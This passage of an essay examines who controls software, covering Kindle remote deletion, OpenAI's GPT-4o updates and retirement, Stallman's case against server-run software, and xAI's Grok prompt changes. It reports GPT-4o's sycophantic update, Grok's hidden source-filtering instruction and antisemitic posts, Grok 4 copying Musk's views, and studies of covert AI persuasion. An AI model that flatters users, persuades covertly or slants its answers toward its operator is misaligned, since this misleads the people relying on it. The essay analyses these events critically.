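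Amazon settled the lawsuit that autumn and agreed not to delete or alter purchased books on Kindles in the United States. It could still do so if the customer consented, if the customer wanted a refund or had not paid, if a court or regulator ordered it, or if doing so was reasonably necessary to protect the customer, the device or the network, for example from malicious code.

Free-software advocates call the mechanism Amazon used a back door, meaning a way for someone else to act on a device without its user's permission. Back doors differ in how much they allow. Stallman says the Kindle's can erase books, and he calls the kind he reports in Windows universal. DRM is a separate mechanism that limits what users can do with their own copies, but it makes the Kindle's back door more effective. If customers could freely copy a Kindle book to another computer, deleting it from the Kindle would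 achieve much less.

The Kindle case is a fairly weak example of abuse, because Amazon had sold illegal copies, had a legal reason to withdraw them, and refunded the buyers. But a bookshop that had sold pirated paperbacks would have had to ask its customers to return them, or leave the rights holder to go to court. Amazon could delete the copies from its customers' Kindles without their consent or a court order.

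The case is better evidence of a power that people did not know about. Poynter (2009) notes that Amazon had removed illegal Kindle editions before, yet Slater was surprised. Pettit defines domination as a capacity to interfere in someone's choices at will and with impunity. By that definition, Amazon's customers had been exposed to domination since they bought their Kindles, including those who never lost a book.

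Seen this way, the refunds and restored annotations largely made up for the loss, but Amazon's promise did little to limit its power to delete books. The promise covered only "these circumstances", and Amazon could decide what those were or change its mind. Even if Bezos was sincere, customers would still have been relying on his goodwill, like the worker in Pettit's example.

Amazon's deletion of two famous novels led to terrible publicity, a lawsuit and a public apology from its chief executive, so the company could reasonably object that it did not act with impunity. That objection is less convincing for an obscure manual that disappears from a dozen devices, and Amazon's earlier removals seem to have attracted much less attention.

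The settlement did more to repair the wrong than the promise did, because a court could hold Amazon to it. But the repair was partial, since Amazon could still delete books and would be the first to judge whether an exception applied. Stallman would want owners to be able to remove the deletion function.

### Locked devices, security and the owner's key

Remote control and signature checks also protect people. A company that can update its devices over the internet can repair a security flaw on all of them, including those whose owners would never install the fix themselves. The journalist Farhad Manjoo, whom Poynter quotes, warned in 2009 that Apple reserved the right to disable any app on any iPhone for any reason. That power would also let Apple disable a malicious app on every iPhone at once.

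Corbet gives other legitimate reasons for signature checks. A company may want to be sure that nobody has tampered with its computers. A laptop's owner may fear an "evil maid" attack, in which somebody who is briefly alone with the machine installs altered software.

Most people cannot tell whether a program is safe. If their device runs only software its manufacturer has approved, they depend on one company with a reputation to lose instead of being exposed to many criminals. That is often a sensible trade, and concern about domination should extend to criminals as well as manufacturers.

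Free-software advocates reply that people can have this protection without giving the manufacturer final control. In a talk transcribed in the Free Software Foundation Europe's *DRM and GPLv3*, Stallman says he sees no harm in signed software when users can choose whether to check the signature. He told LinuxDevices that manufacturers may even build devices that run only signed programs, provided they give the owner the signing key. The owner can then keep accepting the manufacturer's updates, and a criminal without a key still cannot make the device run their programs. If only the manufacturer has the key, the owner has no protection from the manufacturer, and Stallman argues that proprietary software has no security against its own developer.

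Criminals, however, can trick owners into giving away a key or switching off a check. Some manufacturers make this harder. Chromebooks, laptops that run Google's operating system, have a developer mode in which owners can install their own software but lose some features. According to neggles, a commenter on Corbet's article, the security company Sophos publishes a separate signing key for modified software, but its Wi-Fi equipment ignores that key until somebody plugs into a physical port and changes a setting. If the official software is still running, it either reverses the change or raises an alert. A remote attacker would find this hard to exploit.

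Giving the owner a key would not have solved TiVo's business problem. The company could deal with some theft of service on its own servers, because each recorder had a unique key and TiVo kept a record of what service each one should get. But the servers could not stop someone from buying a subsidised recorder and using it for something else, so TiVo would probably have had to charge more for the machine. Stallman would gladly pay more for that freedom, but a family that just wanted a cheap recorder might not.

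The case for the owner's key is also weaker when changed software could injure other people. Another of Corbet's readers, who signs as alison, has worked on potentially dangerous products and doubts that owners would repeat the manufacturer's safety tests. Her example is an X-ray machine, whose failure could hurt a patient who had no say in the change. She suggests dividing such products into a safety-critical part that needs the manufacturer's secret key and an open part that does not.

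Version 3 of the GPL instead distinguishes products for consumers from products for organisations. It would probably exempt the X-ray machine because hospitals buy it, regardless of the danger. A home 3D printer would not be exempt, although a third reader points out that some printing materials need a nozzle hot enough to ignite others. But a careless owner could start the same fire with the manufacturer's original software.

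## GPT-4o: a program that runs only on its owner's servers

TiVo's and Amazon's customers had a copy of the software on a device at home, but GPT-4o's users had no copy at all. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, launched this language model in May 2024 and ran it on servers it controlled, and users reached it through a website or an app. In less than two years, OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering, reversed that change, withdrew the model, brought it back for paying customers and withdrew it again. Users could protest or leave, but they could not undo any of these changes themselves.

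### What OpenAI changed, and when

By April 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April. During training, reward signals score the model's answers, and the training software adjusts the model to produce more answers that score well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that this update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

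Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company's other tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI expected a subtle change and did not announce the update in advance. By Sunday 27 April it could see the problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

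ChatGPT's users could write custom instructions asking for a different tone, but they could not restore the earlier version. But OpenAI repaired the model for everybody within days, including people who had not noticed the flattery or who enjoyed it. If each user had been running a separate copy, many would have kept the bad version much longer.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that there was "no deprecation period at all", and that old GPT-4o conversations would open in GPT-5. Users protested, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Plus subscribers would get GPT-4o back. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that OpenAI soon extended this to all paid plans, which started at $20 a month,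 and that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Users on the free plan did not get it back.

According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), some of those paying users complained in late September after they found that another model was answering in place of GPT-4o, which they had selected, when a conversation turned emotional or sensitive. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained publicly that this was a safety measure, and OpenAI kept doing it.

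On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time, on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, that newer models now had settings for warmth and tone, and that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people use. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people. According to QbitAI, petitioners disputed the percentage because ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and free users could not choose GPT-4o at all. The percentage is therefore a better measure of how many people cared enough to pay and keep switching back to GPT-4o than of how many liked it.

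Programmers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other software send requests to its models, and some users tried to rebuild their old assistant that way. But this also depended on OpenAI. Its published list of model retirements gives 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for the last general-purpose versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI gave three months' notice, on 14 October 2026, although it promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. One poster on OpenAI's community forum complained in a thread title of a shutdown "without required notice".

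Altman's promise has much the same weakness as Amazon's promise about Kindle books. He did not define "plenty of notice", and it turned out to mean 15 days. Users had no way to hold him to a longer period.

OpenAI's conduct also fits Pettit's account of interference fairly closely. The company removed an option in August 2025, then restored it only for people who paid. If the September complaints were accurate, it also misrepresented an option, since the menu showed GPT-4o while another model wrote the answer. OpenAI could do all this without a back door into users' computers.

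But Pettit's definition covers only choices that belong to the person being dominated, and OpenAI can object that what runs on its own computers is OpenAI's choice. Running a model costs money every day, and a restaurant that drops a dish from its menu doesn't dominate its customers. This objection seems right about the servers but is less convincing about copies of the model, because OpenAI could have let people keep GPT-4o without running it for them.

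Some of the model's supporters, the #keep4o community, have demanded that OpenAI release text-only weights. QbitAI describes a more modest proposal from October 2026 by a user called BlueBeba, who wants the finished model but not the training data or methods, and compares this to keeping a dish without asking for the recipe. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation had asked for the weights or, failing that, a promise not to delete them. OpenAI has not responded. It has some reason to hesitate, because families have sued it over GPT-4o, and several of the lawsuits allege that the model manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. If people had their own copies, OpenAI could not repair them the way it repaired the April version.

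### Whose computing is it?

Stallman's objection to this kind of service is older than ChatGPT. In *Who Does That Server Really Serve?* he distinguishes a person's own computing from activities that inherently involve somebody else. He asks whether you could do a whole job on your own computers, without communicating with anyone else's, if you had free software for every part of it, all the data you might need, and computers with enough speed and capacity. If so, the job is your own computing, and he argues that you deserve to control it. He calls having somebody else's server do it for you SaaSS.

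Translation is Stallman's clearest example of service as a software substitute (SaaSS), since a person with the right program could translate a text on their own computer. Buying something from a shop is not SaaSS because the shop has to take part. In his view, most websites aren't SaaSS either, because they publish information or let people communicate.

Stallman considers SaaSS even harder to escape than nonfree software. Users of a nonfree program normally have the executable, and a determined programmer can sometimes change it, as Howard Cannon did when he removed the timer from the MIT lab's copy of Scribe. Users of a service don't have the executable. In his August 2026 interview with Hall, Stallman said that developers mostly do not release language models at all, so users cannot modify them even by patching the executable.

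He also compares SaaSS to a nonfree program with spyware and a universal back door, because users have to send the operator their data and the operator can change the software whenever it likes. GPT-4o's April update was such a change. It altered how the assistant treated people who had not installed anything or agreed to anything new.

A chatbot that rewrites your letter clearly counts as SaaSS by this test, because you supply the letter and nobody else needs to be involved. On Stallman's account, a conversation with GPT-4o is also the user's own computing, because no other person takes part. Some users would dispute that nobody else was involved, since they thought of the model as a friend or partner.

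Stallman does not count web search as SaaSS. He says that searching a collection that the search engine's operator gathered isn't the visitor's own computing in the usual sense, because the visitor did not provide the collection. However, a website owner who has Google search the site's own pages is using SaaSS.

The exception for web search fits badly with the test. The test lets you imagine having any data you need, and with a copy of the search engine's index you could search it at home. If web search is exempt because you did not provide the collection, a similar point applies to chatbots, whose users did not provide the text that the model learned from. Asking a chatbot for the capital of Mongolia is much like searching the web, while asking it to rewrite a letter is much more clearly doing your own computing. Stallman does not make this distinction, and counts every language model on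 a server as SaaSS.

Wikipedia is an easier case because its readers consult published information and its editors take part in a joint project, so the computing belongs to the project. In September 2023 Ihor Radchenko, a contributor to the note-taking and planning program Org mode, suggested that ChatGPT might be a little like Wikipedia, since OpenAI could train its model on people's conversations and users were in a sense editing the model together. Stallman (2023) accepted this as a valid practical point but saw two crucial differences. Wikipedia's editors choose to contribute, separately from consulting the encyclopedia, and they are building a free work that belongs to a community. He described ChatGPT's users as "being taken advantage of".

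The April 2025 update complicates his first difference, because users voluntarily pressed the thumbs-up button and their votes helped change the model. But they could not see how much weight OpenAI gave those votes, or reverse the result as a Wikipedia editor can reverse a bad edit.

Many services combine the two kinds of activity. Stallman treats sharing photos on Flickr as publication and editing them there as SaaSS. In his 2023 talk *A Service as a Software Substitute (SaaSS) is unjust like proprietary software*, the free-software advocate Ian Kelling distinguishes a service's primary purpose from incidental computing. He concedes that the line is not always clear. A chatbot that drafts an email, looks up a train and books the ticket would be hard to classify, since only the first task is entirely the user's own.

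### Free software on someone else's server

Stallman would still object to ChatGPT if OpenAI published all its server software under a free licence. The four freedoms belong to whoever has a copy of the program, and the copy that runs ChatGPT is on OpenAI's server. Free software there would protect OpenAI from its own suppliers, but ChatGPT's users still couldn't change the copy they use. In *Network Services Aren't Free or Nonfree; They Raise Other Issues*, he argues that it makes no sense to call a service free or nonfree. He compares a program to a recipe, which people can copy, and a service to somebody's way of cooking, which they can't.

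Ordinary copyleft also has a gap for programs run on servers. The GPL's conditions apply when someone passes on a copy of the program, so an operator who changes a GPL program and only runs it on a server can keep the changes secret. The GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL) closes this gap by requiring an operator who changes a program and lets people use it over a network to offer them the source code of the changed version. Stallman recommends the AGPL for programs that people often run on servers.

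The AGPL gives skilled users what they need to set up a similar server, with or without changes, and other people can then move to it. Kelling calls publishing a service's code as free software "a huge mitigation" of SaaSS, though he still advises people to avoid such services.

Publishing the source code does not let users change the copy the operator runs. Users may also be unable to confirm that the server runs the published version, much as TiVo owners had trouble confirming what was on their recorders. The licence binds people who build on somebody else's program, so a company that owns all its code can ignore it.

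Suppose somebody else had owned GPT-4o and licensed it to OpenAI under the AGPL, and that the licence had covered its weights as well as its code (whether weights can count as source code is disputed). OpenAI could still have changed the model on its own service overnight in April 2025. But when it withdrew GPT-4o that August, another company or a charity could have started offering the same version, so OpenAI would have had much less power to make the model disappear.

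Stallman advises people not to use SaaSS. He says it may be all right to trust a friend's server for some jobs, just as you might let a friend maintain your computer. He also says a rented server counts as yours if you control what software it runs, although your data would be less secure there than at home.

### Models too large for a home computer

Stallman's advice is fairly easy to follow for photo editors and word processors, which run on almost any computer. Large language models need more powerful hardware. The subject came up on the Emacs developers' mailing list in August 2023, after the programmer Andrew Hyatt proposed an add-on that connects the editor to language models. Stallman wrote that language models on servers "are all SaaSS" and that SaaSS is always unjust.

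Radchenko (2023) replied on 31 August that he did not fully agree. Some of the more powerful models needed at least 64 gigabytes of memory, more than many personal computers had. The test assumes that you have the computers you need, and he argued that for people who did not, a hosted model would be an ordinary service and not SaaSS. He said this applied only if the model had a free licence, so that anyone who bought the hardware could run the same model at home.

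In his answer of 3 September, Stallman (2023) agreed that there might be no practical way to run a certain model except as SaaSS. He called this unfortunate, but wrote that it "does not alter the injustice of SaaSS". He said the movement would not try to stop anyone from using such a service, but should tell people about the injustice so that they could consider it when deciding whether to use one.

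Stallman's reading of the test is the better one. The test concerns what you could do with a computer of any capacity, so the computer you own makes no difference. He states in the current version of his essay that using a service because you can't obtain the necessary computer is still SaaSS.

Radchenko's condition about the licence suggests a stronger objection. People who can't afford the hardware might choose among several hosts of the same free model, just as non-programmers rely on choosing whom to ask for a change. If one host made the model worse, another could keep the old version.

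Stallman could answer that a non-programmer with her own copy keeps the same version until she decides to change it, while a host can change the model without telling her. This difference matters because a user who doesn't notice the change won't think of moving to another host. But if she can see which version is running and can move in an afternoon, the first host has very little power over her, so it is hard to see why the arrangement must always be unjust, though it may well be worse than having her own copy.

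Radchenko himself suggested a compromise on 6 September, pointing out that people can run a model, including a modified one, on a remote server they rent. Two days later Stallman wrote to Hyatt that it is legitimate to offer virtual servers on which customers run the software they choose. Both men therefore agreed on the most practical answer to the hardware problem, which is for users to rent the computer and choose the model themselves.

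Stallman's message to Hyatt was mainly about fine-tuning. Hyatt had pointed out that customers can pay to fine-tune OpenAI's models and that the result is, in a sense, theirs. Stallman called this "SaaSS all the way" and compared it to writing changes to a program without ever being able to apply them to your own copy. OpenAI's retirement rules support his point, since a customer's fine-tuned version shuts down on the same day as its base model. Anyone who paid to fine-tune GPT-4o will lose the result in January 2027 unless they can buy dedicated capacity from OpenAI, which says this may be available to some developers after a shutdown.

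Running a model at home has become more feasible since 2023, but suitable hardware costs about $3,500, according to *Low-resource open source developers pretty much screwed now* by cracauer@, a developer of the free operating system FreeBSD. That would buy more than 14 years of ChatGPT's $20-a-month plan at its 2025 price, though cracauer@ complains that a $20 subscription doesn't buy much. Compared with the $200-a-month plan, the hardware would pay for itself in about a year and a half, ignoring electricity.

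People can also run large models on less powerful computers. In July 2026 a blogger, tsp (2026), described in *Colibri* running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion weights, on an old workstation with 20 gigabytes of memory. The model is far too big to fit in that memory, so the computer keeps most of it elsewhere and fetches parts as needed, which is normally much slower. This may be good enough for a job that can run overnight, but few people would want to hold a conversation that way.

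All of these options require a copy of the model. GPT-4o's users did not have one, so they could not have run it even if they had owned a data centre. In the August 2026 interview, Stallman said that since January he had heard of one language model that seemed to come with all the freedoms, including access to its training inputs. He said he would call it free if that turned out to be true.

### Can dissatisfied users switch?

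Someone might accept Stallman's account of who controls a service and still think that this control hardly matters, because ChatGPT has competitors and a company that treats its users badly will lose them. The events of August 2025 support this view. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) describes a "swift reversal" only days after the model's removal.

But QbitAI notes that this was the campaign's only victory. When OpenAI announced the second removal, users again cancelled subscriptions and an older petition to keep GPT-4o passed 20,000 signatures, but OpenAI went ahead. Although competition gives a company a strong reason to please most of its customers, it gives much less reason to please one in a thousand.

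Switching would not have given those users what they wanted either, because no competitor could offer GPT-4o without OpenAI's permission. That might not matter to somebody who only asks a chatbot an occasional question. Stallman writes that one such service usually can't replace another, but this person can get a good answer from several companies and can switch in minutes. By McCammon's standard, which measures domination by how hard it is to refuse, OpenAI has very little power over them.

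OpenAI has more power over people who have built their work or private lives around one model. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 13% described a practical dependence on GPT-4o, such as a business built around its answers, and about 27% described an emotional attachment. Few described moving to another service. Lai suggests that many users saw the model's character as inseparable from OpenAI's system. One user wrote of a companion called Rui that "he's not Rui" without GPT-4o.

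Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%). Among the 31 posts with words like "forced", the share was 51.6%, but that is too few posts to rely on. Some users therefore made a complaint close to Stallman's, that somebody else was deciding what they could use. But most of them wanted OpenAI to keep running the model, whereas Stallman would tell them to stop using it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a larger study of the same movement, also found discussion of how much power a provider should have over its models. Its largest group of posts, about 30%, covered people's experiences with GPT-4o and their trust in OpenAI.

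The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, and people who had moved to a competitor had little reason to use a hashtag about keeping GPT-4o. The study is good evidence that leaving was hard for some users, but it can't show how many found it easy.

Leaving is also harder when a company ties one service to another. In *The real-life risks of relying on proprietary software*, an article for the Free Software Foundation, Kooyman (2026) cites The Guardian for the claim that schools refusing Google's AI for their students will also lose access to Google Search. If this description of the terms is correct, a school that wants a different chatbot, or none, must give up an unrelated service. Kooyman adds that moving is difficult because schools keep years of assignments and email on these companies' servers, and that Microsoft recently removed email from its free plan for schools.

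Kooyman is campaigning against proprietary software in schools, and a school could use another search engine. But the objection from competition assumes that people can refuse one product without losing others, and terms like these would make that less true. Web search is not SaaSS by Stallman's test, so Google would be using a service that his argument doesn't cover to push schools towards one that he rejects. Students would have even less choice than schools, because the school decides for them.

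Longer notice periods would help people who need time to leave. Lai also proposes archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. Stallman doubts that a contract with the operator protects customers much, because they would have to detect a breach and be able to sue, and the company probably writes the terms to allow many kinds of abuse. A law could set terms the company did not write, though Stallman would still want users to have their own copies.

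Some people already run their own models. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum about running and adapting language models locally. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025 and used software to sort the posts by topic. They then chose heavily discussed posts from the relevant topics (the paper gives both 134 and 124 as the number), and one researcher coded them by theme.

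The forum's members valued reliability, privacy and control over a model on their own machine. They also liked to experiment, and some wanted to avoid companies' restrictions on answers. Lee and colleagues list resistance to "platform instability" among the reasons for choosing open models. The posts predate GPT-4o's flattering update, so this worry did not begin with it. The main deterrents were the difficulty of learning a scattered collection of tools and the better performance of closed models, for example in handling many languages.

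These people were already interested in local models, and the most-discussed posts may overrepresent the most enthusiastic. Even so, the posts show that some users want the control Stallman describes and will put up with inconvenience to get it. Their reasons are mostly practical. Members whom Lee and colleagues call pragmatists welcome any release they can use, even if it contains only the weights, while stricter members also want the training data and code.

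## Grok: an operator changes what its assistant says

OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o affected its manner and who could use it. In 2025, changes made at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, altered what its assistant Grok told people about politics. People can talk to Grok privately or tag it in a post on Musk's social network X, often to check whether a claim is true. Grok's replies to those posts are public, so they also reach people who didn't ask for them.

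### What changed, and how outsiders found out

In February 2025, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and looked at the reasoning it displayed. They found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone and that Musk was not involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed it once users pointed it out. Babuschkin thought this showed the system working, because xAI let users read the prompt. That openness did help users detect the change, but one employee had still been able to change what Grok told everyone about the company's owner.

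At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone at xAI changed the prompt again. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, Grok then answered questions about baseball, video games and the streaming service Max with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Gold points out in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that Musk has often promoted this claim, which a South African court and experts have rejected.

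Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got an answer about the same subject. Chatbot answers normally vary, but Grok's repeated nearly the same points, so she concluded that somebody had written the response into Grok. When Fortune asked Grok for an explanation, its reply attributed the answers to an instruction from "my creators at xAI" (Nolan and Smith, 2025, *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*). The reply is weak evidence by itself, since language models often produce made-up reasons for their answers, but xAI confirmed the main point late the next day.

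xAI said that an employee, whom it did not name, had made an "unauthorized modification" directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It said the employee had "circumvented" its existing review process for prompt changes (Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the statement). The replies echoed Musk's views, but that doesn't establish that he ordered the change. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. According to an AFP report on SpaceDaily, it also promised to set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

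In the same month, Grok questioned how many Jews the Nazis had murdered. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the change of 14 May had caused this.

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added lines to the published prompt. One told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. Another told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. On Monday 7 July, The Verge reported on the new wording (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). On Tuesday Grok praised Hitler, attacked people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). That evening xAI froze Grok's account on X, although people could still use the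 assistant privately.

On Saturday 12 July xAI apologised and instead blamed a software update that had been active for 16 hours and had added old instructions to the prompt. In its statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, xAI identified three lines: that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply "just like a human". xAI concluded that these lines made Grok go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones.

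Others doubted that the prompt alone could explain Grok's behavior. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* quotes an expert who thought a change in training more likely. On the day of the apology, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative). The two explanations are compatible, since a small change to the prompt might be enough to make a badly trained model behave this way. xAI found its three lines by experimenting with the instructions, and nobody outside the company could repeat those experiments on the system that had been running.

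The July incident complicates Stallman's argument. In May somebody apparently got Grok to talk about a chosen subject, though far more often than they could have intended. In July it is hard to believe that anyone at xAI wanted the result. A company can evidently have sole power to change an assistant and still be bad at predicting what a change will do. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond". Users may be worse off under such a company than under one that understands the effects of its changes.

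Users also contributed to the harm. NPR describes neo-Nazi accounts goading Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, and Musk said it had been "too compliant to user prompts". In one thread Grok tagged an X account as belonging to a woman in a screenshot, but the account appeared to have nothing to do with her. More control for users would not have protected the account's owner. Private copies of Grok would have helped, because their output would not have appeared automatically on X under Grok's name.

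### How much can a hidden instruction do?

The May change was so obvious that it probably persuaded few people. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler change in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

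For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote on a ballot proposal. By that measure, the covert campaign gained 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation gained 21 (16.9 to 24.9). The covert campaign's interval includes zero, so the campaign may not have changed any votes, although its effect on the full three-question scale was barely statistically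 significant.

The chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers tried five weeks in to steer everybody towards economics with a news story and suggested topics. The lack of openings can't fully explain the small effect, because the estimate was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people who did receive an argument. The covert remarks were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open condition.

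Participants in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues infer that a company that tried this could lose customers. That may be true, but although the covert group said they were less willing to continue, they sent about as many messages as the other groups during the eight weeks.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied the effects of persuasive conversations once they have begun. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared each result with the effect of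 a chat on a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it did not produce a statistically clear improvement.

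In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and message length, that fell to about 12 and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much it had made up. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

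If the operator of an assistant with a billion users gave it an instruction like the one Velez and colleagues tested, and everyone responded as their participants did, a shift of one percentage point would be ten million people. But the confidence interval runs from a modest backfire to 37 million people, and the estimate comes from American voters and a policy on which few of them had firm views. Velez and colleagues would expect a smaller effect in a high-profile election. However, they used a restrained instruction and did not retrain the model to be more persuasive, as an operator could.

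The 21-point result is even harder to scale up, because it depends on people giving the AI their attention for a whole conversation, and an operator can't make a billion people do that. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people for conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes, and they acknowledge that such conditions are hard to reproduce elsewhere.

Grok's situation on X differs from both experiments. It probably gets more openings there, since people tag it in arguments that are already about politics. But its public replies are usually under 450 characters, which leaves little room for 37 claims, and anyone can compare them. A private assistant can argue at greater length, and fewer people see its replies.

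Neither study tested an instruction to leave out certain sources, like the one xAI's employee gave Grok in February. Someone who asks a factual question and gets a filtered answer has lost something even if their vote stays the same. The studies also didn't measure the power to choose who gets help. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could tilt political contests by deciding "which positions their models will, and will not, argue for". An operator could do this openly by letting one campaign use its assistant to write to voters and refusing the other.

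### Unused power and machines without a will

A one-point effect would not reassure Hamilton much. He accepts that research has eased some fears about how social media algorithms affect people's opinions, but argues that the algorithms' potential to influence society still compromises users' freedom. In his view, company executives dominate users, in Pettit's sense, when they decide what people see and answer to hardly any of them.

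Pettit's definition allows for degrees, which is a difficulty for Hamilton's argument. If a company could move opinion by at most a point, its power over opinion would be real but small, so Hamilton needs some evidence of how large the effect is before anyone can say how much it should worry us. His argument is stronger for power over information. Anyone who can edit Grok's prompt can decide which sources it ignores, and the February instruction determined this completely for one question.

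Hamilton considers the objection that users can leave. He answers that avoiding algorithms altogether would mean almost giving up the internet, and that people who leave still live under politicians whom the remaining users helped to elect. The first answer hardly applies to Grok, which has several good competitors. The second is better because it covers people who have never opened X, but it holds only if the operator can shift votes, so the one-point result is relevant after all.

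Another objection is that newspapers and television channels have the same power. Hamilton agrees, and says someone could make a republican case against them too. In practice, though, everyone who buys a newspaper gets the same text, so critics can point to it, whereas an assistant can give each person a different answer in private. For example, Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued for basic income with some people and against it with others.

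In *Rule by Automation* (2022), which Hamilton summarises, the philosophers Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram took a more hopeful view of automated decisions in government. They gave three reasons why algorithms might reduce domination. An algorithm has no will, so it can't be anybody's master. It removes the need for officials to use discretion when they apply a rule. And it is free of the human biases that come from mood, hunger or pride.

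The first reason is correct about Grok but doesn't help its users, whose possible masters are xAI and its employees. The second reason may well hold for an office where hundreds of clerks each interpret a rule in their own way, but automation does not remove the discretion of whoever writes the rule. In May one employee's decision changed Grok's answers to everyone at once, which no single clerk could have done. Steadiness of mood did not help either, since Grok consistently repeated the employee's point to everyone, though this consistency eventually exposed the change.

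Sparks and Jayaram would probably accept all this, because they claim only that automation could reduce domination "under the right conditions". Under those conditions, the people's representatives put the system into use, citizens can challenge its decisions, and it does not "simply transmit the will of its creators". Nobody elected xAI, and people could challenge Grok's instructions only by complaining and hoping the company responded.

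Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, shows that a system can pass on its creator's views without being told to. xAI found that when people asked for the model's opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said on the subject so that it could agree with them. An inspector would have found no instruction to copy Musk. xAI then changed the prompt to tell Grok to give its own reasoned view, and Willison (2025) reproduces the change.

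Hamilton also quotes Pettit's view that unjust interference is "a more or less intentional attempt to worsen an agent's situation of choice". The May change fits that definition fairly easily, at least on the employee's part. The July posts look more like negligence, although they did more harm. Domination is therefore an incomplete guide to what can go wrong with an assistant, since even a perfectly accountable company could have released the July update by mistake.

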